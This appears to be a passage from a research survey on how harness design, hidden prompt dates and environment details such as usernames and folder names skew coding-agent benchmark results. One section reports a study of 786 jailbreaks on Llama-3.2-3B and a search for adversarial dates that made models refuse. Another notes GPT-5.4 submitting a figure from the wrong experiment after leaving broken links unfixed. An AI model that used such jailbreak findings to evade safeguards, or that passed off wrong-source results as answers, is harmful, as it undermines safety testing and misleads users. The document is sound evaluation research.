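A harness that never trims the history is simpler than one that does, but it can treat models less equally. With a 32,000-token window and no trimming, Nemotron 550B, the largest Nemotron model, came last of the four, behind much smaller Nemotron models. Most attempts ended because the history no longer fitted in the window. Nemotron 550B was probably affected most because it works for longer, typically taking 70 to 74 turns in the large window, while Nemotron 30B took about 40. Trimming restored the expected order even in the small window.

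Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, studied this part of the harness in more detail. The control version keeps the whole history in the prompt and ends the attempt when the window is full. The altered version starts shortening old tool results once the prompt fills half the window. It keeps the newest four results complete and reduces longer results before them to their beginning and end, keeping less text the older they are. It also detects stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way, and prompts the model to try something else. A few safeguards against badly formed or forbidden commands are included too. Because the experiment tested all these changes together, it can't show the effect of shortening alone.

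Lewis gave four models 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. The altered harness raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 for Qwen3.6, as mentioned earlier, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8, from 22 to 53 for Devstral and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron. The models kept their order, but Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one. Each version of the harness ran only once per model, but Devstral probably did gain more than Nemotron. Their gains differed by nearly three standard errors on a finer measure, the average share of the required tests that a fix made pass.

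With a window of 262,144 tokens, the advantage disappeared. Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks in the control version and 101 in the altered one. Trimming may therefore matter little to evaluators who can use a large window, unless their tasks are also long. mini-SWE-agent doesn't condense its history, and in Liu and Han's first run, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed a 131,000-token window and failed on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so on only two.

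### Command limits and a mismatched program

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three models in three harnesses on the remaining 642 tasks. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have no such cap and add tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
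|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

A 30-second cap did no visible harm to GLM-5.3, although such a cap should hurt a model that runs long tests more than one that mostly reads. GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness, while Inkling spent about half of its time reading and searching. GLM-5.3 may have avoided harm because an agent can run a long job in the background and wait for it. These scores are also so close to 100% that a small handicap would be hard to see. The one large difference is Inkling's poor result in Pi, and its cause is unknown.

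Dan and colleagues also found a fault that affected the models unequally. Pi and OpenCode gave every model a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. This caused failures only when an agent rebuilt part of the project with the harness's copy. In 13 attempts, the grader crashed after such a rebuild, and the attempt counted as a failure. Kimi K3 lost seven attempts this way, GLM-5.3 four and Inkling two. Five of Kimi K3's were in Pi and two in OpenCode, which could explain up to 0.5 of the 1.7 points between its scores in those harnesses. That gap was the only statistically significant one for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

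### Different routes to an answer

In CORE-Bench, an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version with 39 tasks. An agent can answer some of these either from the text the code prints or from a figure. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of the original code and 3% from figures. In a harness called CORE-Agent, the same model took 21% from text and 31% from figures.

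The switch was larger for GPT-5.4, which read figures in 1% of cases in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Agents that read a figure after the code had run properly were right 93% of the time, but those that did so after abandoning the code were right only about half the time.

In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 20, whereas in OpenCode they solved 32 and 33. Nadgir and colleagues used different reasoning settings in different harnesses, but that probably explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.4 scored between 92% and 97% in Codex at every setting from low to extra high. CORE-Agent is built on smolagents, the general-purpose framework that Zhu and colleagues suggest as a common standard, so building a harness on such a framework evidently doesn't guarantee that it will suit all models equally.

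One task shows how such a gap can arise. In CORE-Agent, the links to the task's data pointed to a folder from a different run. Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the links, made new ones and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. The harness did measure a real skill, repairing a broken setup, but the task was meant to test something else.

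### Training on one harness's transcripts

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (Breunig, 2026) argues, as Zhu and colleagues do, that the big laboratories train their own harness designs into their models. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from open models, because researchers can compare them before and after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified to compare four fine-tuned models with the two models they were fine-tuned from. Two of the four, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on transcripts of agents in the OpenHands harness, and the other two were trained differently.

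| Tasks solved (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the starting model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the starting model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius lost 29 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of the model's requests. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these differences, since the models vary less before fine-tuning.

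The table supports this only in part. The starting models' scores also vary between harnesses, by 21 and 14 points, and Qwen3-32B loses almost three-quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent without any fine-tuning. The gain from fine-tuning in each harness is more informative. For Nebius, fine-tuning added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, as the theory predicts. For SWE-Lego, it added 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, so its training carried over completely. The OpenHands scores for all four fine-tuned models come from earlier reports, which may have used different settings.

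In a cleaner experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts in Claude Code and measured it before and after in three harnesses. It gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They stress that it improved in all three, so it must have learned something general. But the fine-tuned model would score well ahead of the original on a leaderboard that used Claude Code and almost level with it on one that used OpenCode.

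A harness that seems neutral can make useful training look harmful. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, in mini-SWE-agent. After fine-tuning on example transcripts, it solved 24.7% in the same harness. The fine-tuned model solved 35.0% in a harness developed alongside it, and the number of attempts that ended without a fix to grade fell from 155 to 64.

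*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a model's result in a harness in terms of a ceiling, the best result the harness allows, and a mismatch, the amount the model loses by using the harness imperfectly. Training in a harness reduces the mismatch but does not change the ceiling. A harness would treat two models alike if their mismatches were equal, but models are trained differently, and no harness design can make up for that in every case.

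Tuning a harness to one model also makes it treat models unequally. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that automatically builds a harness for a given model to use in software security work. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Developers of a supposedly neutral harness also have to debug it with some model, and the fixes they keep may suit that model best.

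### Vendors' harnesses on private tasks

If vendors fit their models and harnesses to each other, each model should do better in its own vendor's harness than in an independent one. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 private tasks, with two attempts at each, and found no detectable advantage on average for either vendor's harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, an independent harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 54.4% in deepagents.

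GPT-5.5 also led Claude Opus 4.8, by 6.8 points in the vendors' harnesses and 4.4 in deepagents. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use the same independent harness for every model. But if the errors in the two comparisons are independent, the 95% interval for the change in that lead runs from roughly −8 to +13 points, so deepagents could still favour one of the models considerably.

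The average for Claude Opus 4.8 combines two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind deepagents on 61 tasks from private code repositories, but 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, and it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results. The pool of 80 also over-represents tasks on which the two vendors' products had disagreed in an earlier round (30%, against 9% of all available tasks). The split gives a good hypothesis for a new experiment, but without that experiment it is not a sound basis for choosing a harness.

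How timeouts were scored mattered about as much as the harness. Each attempt had a 20-minute limit, which Claude Opus 4.8 reached in 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents but only once in Anthropic's harness. The grader still checked whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. An early planning document had said such attempts would count as failures. Under that rule, the pass rate in deepagents would have dropped from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would have led by nearly 6 points.

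### Strong models in simple harnesses

A small average difference between two harnesses can hide unequal treatment of individual models. Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which seems to support the usual defence of minimal harnesses, that strong models hardly need anything more. But Claude Code scored 1.8 and 1.4 points lower than mini-SWE-agent with the two Qwen models, and 1.6 and 2.0 points higher with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. Changing the harness would therefore shift the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by almost 4 points. That shift may be partly due to chance, since the test for whether the harness effect differs between models gave p = 0.06.

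DeepSeek's own harness gave its model no special advantage either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in that harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the interaction between model and harness accounted for about a seventh as much variance as the model did. These are good results for simple harnesses, at least in bug fixing with plenty of room for the history.

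The defence is weaker outside those conditions. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses. In the later version of their benchmark, Yao and colleagues found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on a lenient measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on a stricter one (+0.16). General strength can also be a poor guide, since Mistral-Medium-3.5 was the best of Fan and colleagues' four models except when it had only a shell.

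### When "neutral" is a fair description

Evaluators can judge neutrality only by comparing harnesses. One method is to measure how far the gap between two models changes from one harness to another:

shift = [B(X, H₁) − B(Y, H₁)] − [B(X, H₂) − B(Y, H₂)]

For Nemotron 550B and Mistral on SWE-bench Verified, with H₁ as the shell-only version and H₂ as the standard one, the shift is 24.0 − (−2.8) = 26.8 points. This shows that the two versions give different results, but not which is fairer.

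*When Agents Fail* (2026) instead rates each harness relative to the best one observed for the same model. By that standard, OpenCode served three models about equally well. A similar test is to divide each score in Fan and colleagues' experiment by the model's best score in any of their 22 settings. In the standard version, all four models reached between 94% and 99% of their best. In the shell-only version, they reached 39%, 91%, 100% and 66%. For these models and this kind of work, the standard harness, which is more elaborate, was much more neutral than the shell-only one. This method can mislead when nobody has yet built a good harness for a model, because a poor one will then seem to serve it well.

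A harness can be neutral only for a particular set of models, tasks and limits. mini-SWE-agent is neutral to within about 4 points for models that handle a shell well and are fixing bugs with reasoning switched on and a large context window. An evaluator who adds a model from a new developer, shortens the window or changes the kind of task has to check neutrality again.

A proper check requires many runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test of two models in two harnesses needs about nine runs of each combination to show that changing the harness shifts the gap between the models by less than 3 points. Even then, if the harnesses have no bias, the test would show this only four times in five. A simpler precaution, which often needs only a single run, is to count for each model the attempts that ended because of a missing tool, an unreadable request, a full context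 window, a time limit or a reply cut short, as happened to Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode. If one model has many more of these than the others, the harness is probably not neutral for that model.

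## How a hidden date in the prompt changes results

Many systems write today's date above the evaluator's instructions, so the prompt changes every day even if the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Two studies from late 2026 changed only that date. The change altered which questions a model got right, but two ordinary dates usually gave nearly the same overall score. Both studies used single questions rather than agent tasks.

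### Where the date comes from

A model reads one continuous text, so a program has to join the system prompt (the general instructions), the user's request and any tool results. For an open model, this program is the chat template, which developers publish with the model. In Meta's format for Llama 3.1, the text first states that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, then gives a date, such as "Today Date: 23 July 2024", before the system prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied six models in *The Date You Didn't Set*, five of which have templates that read the computer's clock. Llama 3.1's template uses 26 July 2024 unless someone supplies another date.

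The software that runs the model can also add a date. vLLM, a program for serving open models, fills in the current date for OpenAI's gpt-oss models when nobody specifies one. According to a comment in its code, this "brings non-determinism". vLLM looks up the date each time it builds this part of the prompt, so the date could change during an agent run that continues past midnight.

People who use a model over the internet often can't see the date in its prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, even with a custom system prompt that contained only "speak french". Qwen3's template contains no date, but Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that the model still gave the correct date through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

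Adding a tool can also change the date a model gives. A developer in Bogotá described an example in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. On the evening of 13 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly repeated the date in the developer's system prompt. With OpenAI's web search tool attached, it answered 14 August without running a search. The tool had added more than 4,000 tokens to the prompt, including the UTC date, which was already 14 August.

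Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards, including lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and found that none fixes the prompt's date by default or records it as a field in the results. Four save the full prompt, but mostly in optional logs or a cache. The team also read 16 conference papers that used models with a template that reads the clock. None stated the date in the prompt, although 10 gave the temperature or an equivalent setting and 13 gave the type of graphics processor.

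A date can stay fixed by accident. Saved prompts from the Open LLM Leaderboard contained the date 26 July 2024, although the run took place two months later. One of the 16 papers used an old software library that makes the template default to the same date, so updating the library would have caused the date to start changing.

### Flips that cancel in the average

Zahran and colleagues tested their six models, which have 3 to 24 billion parameters, on 96 items from each of four benchmarks: multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), instructions with checkable conditions (IFEval) and short Python functions (HumanEval). The models always output the most likely next token. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference in answers between two dates was caused by the date.

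The study compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026 for each of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Switching between two dates flipped the results on a median of 6.6% of items, and up to 23.7% in the most sensitive combination, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points. Moving the date by a single day flipped a median of 4.3%. With the date held fixed, changing the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, flipped 4.2%.

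| Items flipped (%), average over four benchmarks | Different batch size | Next day | Two dates in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The choice of model matters much more than the kind of date change. For every model except the two Llamas, tomorrow's date flips about as many items as a date a year away. This suggests these models mostly react to a small change in the prompt's wording rather than to what the date means. The Llama models respond more to the month, and January dates change Llama-3.2-3B's output the most.

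The score barely moves because most flips cancel, as they do between reruns. A flip rate of 6.6% is about six items out of 96. Six random flips would change the total by 1.9 items on average, or about 2 points, which is close to the measured 2.3. On a 500-item benchmark, the same flip rate would typically move the score by less than 1 point.

A hidden date is a bigger problem for studies of individual answers than for reports of the average score. A list of the questions a model fails will depend partly on the day of the test, and so will any training set built from those failures. The wording of the final answer changed in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When Zahran and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge pairs of differing answers to the same instruction, it consistently preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of cases. Scores on a benchmark that uses such a judge may therefore shift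 because of changes that don't affect a pass/fail check.

Some pairs of dates can still produce large gaps. Zahran and colleagues added the six dates in 2024–2026 that most altered each model's output, then measured the largest gap between any two of the roughly 15 dates. The median gap rose to 6.2 points. The largest was 24 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, where the model often got stuck repeating itself and never gave a final answer.

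### The best and worst days of a year

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, with each date of 2024 in the prompt. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points and reached 6.1. The gap averaged 4.8 points on HumanEval and 7.8 on GSM8K, where the largest was 14.4. These figures measure something different from the 2.3 points above, so they don't contradict it.

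The gap between the best and worst of many noisy results grows with the number of results, even if the noise stays the same. For independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is:

- 1.1σ for 2 dates
- 3.0σ for 9 dates
- 5.9σ for 365 dates

The gap between the highest and lowest scores should therefore be about five times as large across a year of dates as across two dates, even if no date has an unusual effect. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 2.1 points on MMLU, but its scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so two randomly chosen dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points. An evaluator who runs a benchmark on one day and repeats it on another should expect a difference closer to 0.6 points than to 2.1.

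The number of questions also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list 1,319 problems for GSM8K, but nearly all their published gaps on it are whole multiples of 1/132, so they probably used about a tenth of the problems. With 132 problems, a flip rate of less than 5% between dates would be enough to produce their average gap of 7.8 points over a year, and a rate of about 15% would be enough to produce the largest. Zahran and colleagues found flip rates in this range, so the two studies agree better than they appear to from their headline numbers.

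The mathematics results also include some ordinary sampling variation. For long answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left each model at its default temperature and fixed the random seed, the starting number for the computer's random choices. They checked that the same seed and date always gave the same answer. But a different date slightly shifts the probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token, and the rest of the answer is then effectively a new sample. To separate the date's effect from sampling variation, they would have had to run one date with many seeds and see whether the scores varied less.

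The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because the experimenters read the answer directly from the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. Here the date mainly changes answers that were nearly tied. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when the choice was the same on every date, and 42% when it wasn't. GPT-OSS 120B had the largest gap, 6.1 points, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This model normally reasons before it answers, but here it had to answer immediately. It scored 32% without a date in the prompt, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the gap is a poor guide to how it behaves in normal use.

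Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the effect of the date with that of other disturbances using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). All of these figures are for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Date (all of 2024) | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt (6 versions) | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options (5 orders) | 0.75% |
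| Batch size (8 settings) | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision (3 settings) | 0.52% |
| Graphics processor (3 types) | 0.48% |

Changing the date has the same effect as rewording the system prompt, as expected if the model is sensitive to any change in that part of the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than batch size, precision or hardware. This conclusion is less certain because three or eight settings give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Zahran and colleagues also found that changing the batch size flipped about as many items as changing the date by one day.

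There is also no good date to choose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a date that raised one model's multiple-choice score above its yearly average was no more likely than chance to raise another's. Without a date, every model scored within its usual range. Changing the date in the prompt did alter the ranking, but mainly among models with similar scores. For example, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS 120B swapped first and second place on MMLU when the date changed from 26 to 27 June 2024, and without a date they scored 82.6% and 83.3%.

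Between 3 and 9 December 2025, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, their only proprietary model, on the multiple-choice questions, with reasoning off and the temperature at 0. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, but scores varied between days by up to 4 points on GPQA. The date in the prompt is a likely cause, but OpenAI could also have changed something else on its servers. The researchers couldn't hold the date constant to check.

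### How one token changes a long answer

As with reruns, one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output.

In one example, Zahran and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the zeros of x² + 1 in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. When the prompt contained the date 10 February 2025, the model tried x = 1, wrote that 1² + 1 = 2, and concluded from this that there were no zeros. When the date was 12 February, it wrote that 1² + 1 = 0 and so gave the correct answer.

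Long answers offer more opportunities for such a change. If a new date has a small probability *q* of changing the choice at each token, the chance that two answers of *T* tokens differ somewhere is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If *q* is one in a thousand, a one-token answer will almost never change, but a 500-token answer will change 39% of the time and a 5,000-token answer more than 99% of the time. Most changes are harmless, since a model can word a correct solution in many ways. Still, when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU, its score varied more between dates, although sampling may again have contributed.

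### Jailbreaks and the search for harmful dates

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a request it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date 26 April 2026 in the prompt. All 786 worked again with that date. With eight other dates between 2024 and 2026, between 15% and 32% failed, depending on the date. More than half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them.

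The experimenters selected only jailbreaks that worked on 26 April, so changing the date could only turn successes into failures. Attacks that failed on that date might have worked on another, so the result doesn't show that the model was safer on other dates. In a small pilot, changing the batch size also made 9 of 32 successful jailbreaks fail, which suggests that the date isn't special. The team did not select its safe questions that sound dangerous in this way, and on those, no date between 2024 and 2026 significantly changed how often any model refused. A safety team that keeps a library of working jailbreaks should still expect some to stop working just because the date has changed.

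Zahran and colleagues also looked beyond ordinary variation and searched deliberately for harmful dates. The search covered about 3.7 million date strings from the years 0 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February, and used the model's internal calculations to find those that most altered its output. The worst, 17 January 3846, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 36.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 20.8 points with dates in 1941 and 1963. The other four models had no statistically significant losses.

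The Llama models lost points mostly by refusing to answer, sometimes because the date seemed inconsistent with their stated knowledge cutoff. The exact date also mattered, since 14 July 3846 did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's score. With dates between 2024 and 2026, the largest loss for any model was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on IFEval, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The more realistic risk is a computer whose clock has reset to 1 January 1970. That date affected accuracy no more than a random date did, but only 45% of the stored jailbreaks still worked with it.

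### What a test on agents would need

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on an agent that takes many steps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) adds timestamps to an agent's messages, but it tests whether the agent accounts for how much time has passed. *AgentDiff* (2026) follows small changes to a question through several steps of an agent's work and reports that changes in meaning make the work diverge more deeply than changes in presentation. For a task like fixing `parse_price`, a new date is probably closer to a change in presentation.

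The closest experiment, in Nguyen's *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), tested four hidden differences in the prompt other than the date, including a swapped chat template. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, to fix bugs in 231 tasks, for a total of 4,620 runs. Nguyen detected no change in the pass rate. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 4.4 to a gain of 0.4. The test might have missed a moderate effect, partly because the model solved only about one task in five, and a slightly worse prompt can't lower the score on a task the model already fails every time. In another of Nguyen's experiments, 83 of 128 tasks failed in all eight runs.

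For agents, runs on different dates also need to be compared with repeated runs on the same day, because agents usually run with some randomness, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that even identical runs soon diverge. If a new date only reshuffles the model's choices, two runs on different days will flip no more tasks than two runs on the same day. The 6.6% flip rate should therefore not be added to rerun variation as a separate source of error. It is still unknown whether some dates raise or lower an agent's average pass rate.

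A hidden date in the prompt can change results when the task depends on the date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a developer's test of a scheduling agent with search results saved on 6 February 2026. The developer instructed four models to act as though it were still that day. Three did, but GPT-5 mini detected a conflict with OpenAI's hidden date and answered 12 February. An agent that uses the hidden date may book the wrong day even if it does everything else correctly.

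A proper test would use an open model, so that the experimenters could set the date in the template. They would also have to set the container's clock to match, because an agent with a shell can look up the date and notice a mismatch. Testing eight dates between 2024 and 2026, with nine runs of 500 tasks for each date, would take 36,000 attempts. If scores from reruns with the same date have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test would detect an additional 1-point standard deviation between dates nearly 90% of the time.

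Runs for different dates should be mixed in one queue, as Nguyen did with different versions of a prompt, so that a busy or faulty machine doesn't affect only one date. The tasks should be ones that the agent solves only some of the time. A separate set of tasks should involve deadlines, expiry dates or software releases, because averaging these with ordinary bug fixes could hide a large effect.

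## What file paths, terminal output and instruction files do to an agent

A hidden date usually reaches the model through the prompt, but a coding agent also receives text from the computer it works on, with more at every step. Evaluators rarely choose any of this text. Many harnesses put the working directory and operating system in the first prompt. Error messages then repeat full file paths, which often include the username, and the agent also sees whatever its commands print.

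### Usernames, folders and operating systems

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), by Waldek Mastykarz, describes several cases from the company's own testing. In one, evaluators tested whether an agent would pick Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt didn't name a provider. They ran the test under the username `azureuser`, so every file path the agent saw contained the word "azure". The agent picked Azure, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether it would have done so anyway.

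In other tests, agents wrote weaker code in folders with names like `poc` (short for proof of concept) or `test`. They skipped authentication, simplified error handling and wrote fixed values into the code. Microsoft also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, on Windows, but Python or Node.js on Linux.

These are practitioners' observations, and Microsoft published them without the number of runs, model names or pass rates. It also doesn't report a comparison run under a different username. The general idea is still plausible. Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends React in an empty chat and Svelte in a folder full of Svelte files.

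The machine an agent runs on is only one influence on which tools it chooses. Amplifying, a research site, gave two coding agents 60 open-ended prompts across five repositories and recorded 1,452 tool choices. The two agents sometimes chose different products for the same prompt in the same repository. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* lists constraints from the environment as an influence alongside training data, vendors and users' settings.

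The operating system may also affect how well an agent works. Microsoft thinks models handle the Linux shell better than PowerShell, the Windows equivalent, because their training data contains far more examples of the Linux shell. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on GitHub issues. GPT-5.5 solved 40.0% of the Linux tasks in SWE-agent but only 26.7% of the Windows tasks in a similar harness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 28.4% and 30.0%. On Windows, agents more often failed to run the project or reproduce the bug, and less often got the fix wrong, which fits Microsoft's explanation. But the two systems had different tasks, and the percentages suggest there were only 60 on Windows, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 there would be two tasks.

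*OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to restore a project's missing support for either Linux or Windows. The best result was 26.4% on the 91 Linux tasks and 20.4% on the 49 Windows tasks. This is weak evidence about which system is harder for agents, because the Linux figure is the best of 18 pairings of model and harness and the Windows figure is the best of six. The 6-point gap is also less than one standard error. A clean test would need the same tasks on both systems.

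### How to test the effect of a folder name

The claim about `poc` folders is easier to test. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In each of 96 tasks, an agent had to write a web application in a project that could already contain up to five unrelated ones. The researchers then attacked the new application to look for weaknesses, such as passwords stored as plain text. They kept the task the same and varied only the security of the existing applications. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the share of working, secure new applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

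A folder name is a much weaker hint than five complete applications, so an experiment should be able to detect an effect of about 3 points. It could use the same 96 tasks in otherwise identical containers, with four folder names:

- `/workspace/project`, a neutral name that Microsoft recommends
- `/workspace/poc`
- `/workspace/production`
- `/workspace/heron`, an unrelated word

The last name, `heron`, is included because Zahran and colleagues found that almost any small change to a prompt flips some results. In half of the attempts, the prompt would also ask for good security practice. If Microsoft is right, agents should write fewer secure applications in `poc` than in `project` or `heron`, and the difference should shrink when the prompt mentions security.

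The number of attempts depends on how often results flip by chance. Even without a terminal, some do. When Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, repeated 70 single-reply coding tasks with identical prompts at temperature 0, six outcomes changed. If two attempts disagree a share *f* of the time, detecting a difference *d* four times in five takes about

n ≈ 8f / d²

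pairs of attempts. With *f* at 13%, the rate Liu and Han found on hard tasks, and *d* at 3 points, that is about 1,150 pairs, or 12 attempts at each task in each folder. Four folders and two prompts make 9,216 attempts. Security results may flip more often than this, which would raise the number. With only 20 attempts in each folder, the difference between two folders would have a standard deviation of 8 points from chance alone, so a team that tried a few runs could easily see an effect that wasn't there.

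### Early warnings and later errors

Suppose an agent changes `parse_price` so that it returns nothing for an empty string. The checkout code adds the result to a total, which now fails when the string is empty. A language server, a program that checks code while someone edits it, can report at once that the total may receive an empty value. If the harness passes this warning on, the agent can fix the checkout code in its next edit. Otherwise, the agent may make several more changes that rely on the mistake before a test crashes in a file it has never opened.

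Microsoft reports seeing agents correct themselves in this way, and notes that a developer's machine usually has a language server while a test container may not. The harness also affects which warnings the model sees. The one described in *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks them, removes duplicates, and limits the number per file and in total.

No controlled study seems to have measured how much these warnings help an agent. The closest evidence is probably the 3-point gain from SWE-agent's syntax checker. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that language-server tools improved two models' results on SWE-bench Verified, but attributes this to the models finding the right code more directly, which is a different benefit.

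Warnings can also lead to unnecessary edits. In *LintEval* (2026), models rewrite files to remove warnings from a linter, a program that checks code for style problems and likely mistakes. With three rounds of feedback, all three models tested removed more warnings from the files that still worked, but slightly fewer files worked. A checker warns only about properties it can analyse, so an agent can resolve every warning and still break something else.

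### Missing and misleading output

Harnesses cut long outputs short, and the missing part may contain the cause of an error. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) examined 56,164 tool outputs from 600 agent runs in SWE-agent and OpenHands. Only 518 outputs (0.9%) included a notice that the harness had cut them, but these were spread across 367 runs, or about three in five.

The wording of the notice may matter. When the harness added advice, such as a suggestion to search more narrowly, the agent's next action narrowed its request in 76.9% of 468 cases, compared with 44.0% of 50 cases after a bare notice. But the advice wasn't assigned at random, the sample of bare notices is small, and those notices may have been for different kinds of output. Kumar's data also can't show whether the agents found what was missing, and they exclude runs that hit their step limit, where a lost error message could have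 done the most damage.

Arjmandi tested truncation directly by comparing limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per output on 12 tasks. The result was inconclusive because the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so it's unclear whether any had reached the limit. Few probably did, since the lower limit is roughly 7,500 tokens and about nine in ten outputs in Kumar's sample had fewer than 1,300. A useful test would need tasks with long outputs. It could also use a much tighter limit, like the one in a run by Lewis where the harness cut an old result from 26,684 characters to 512.

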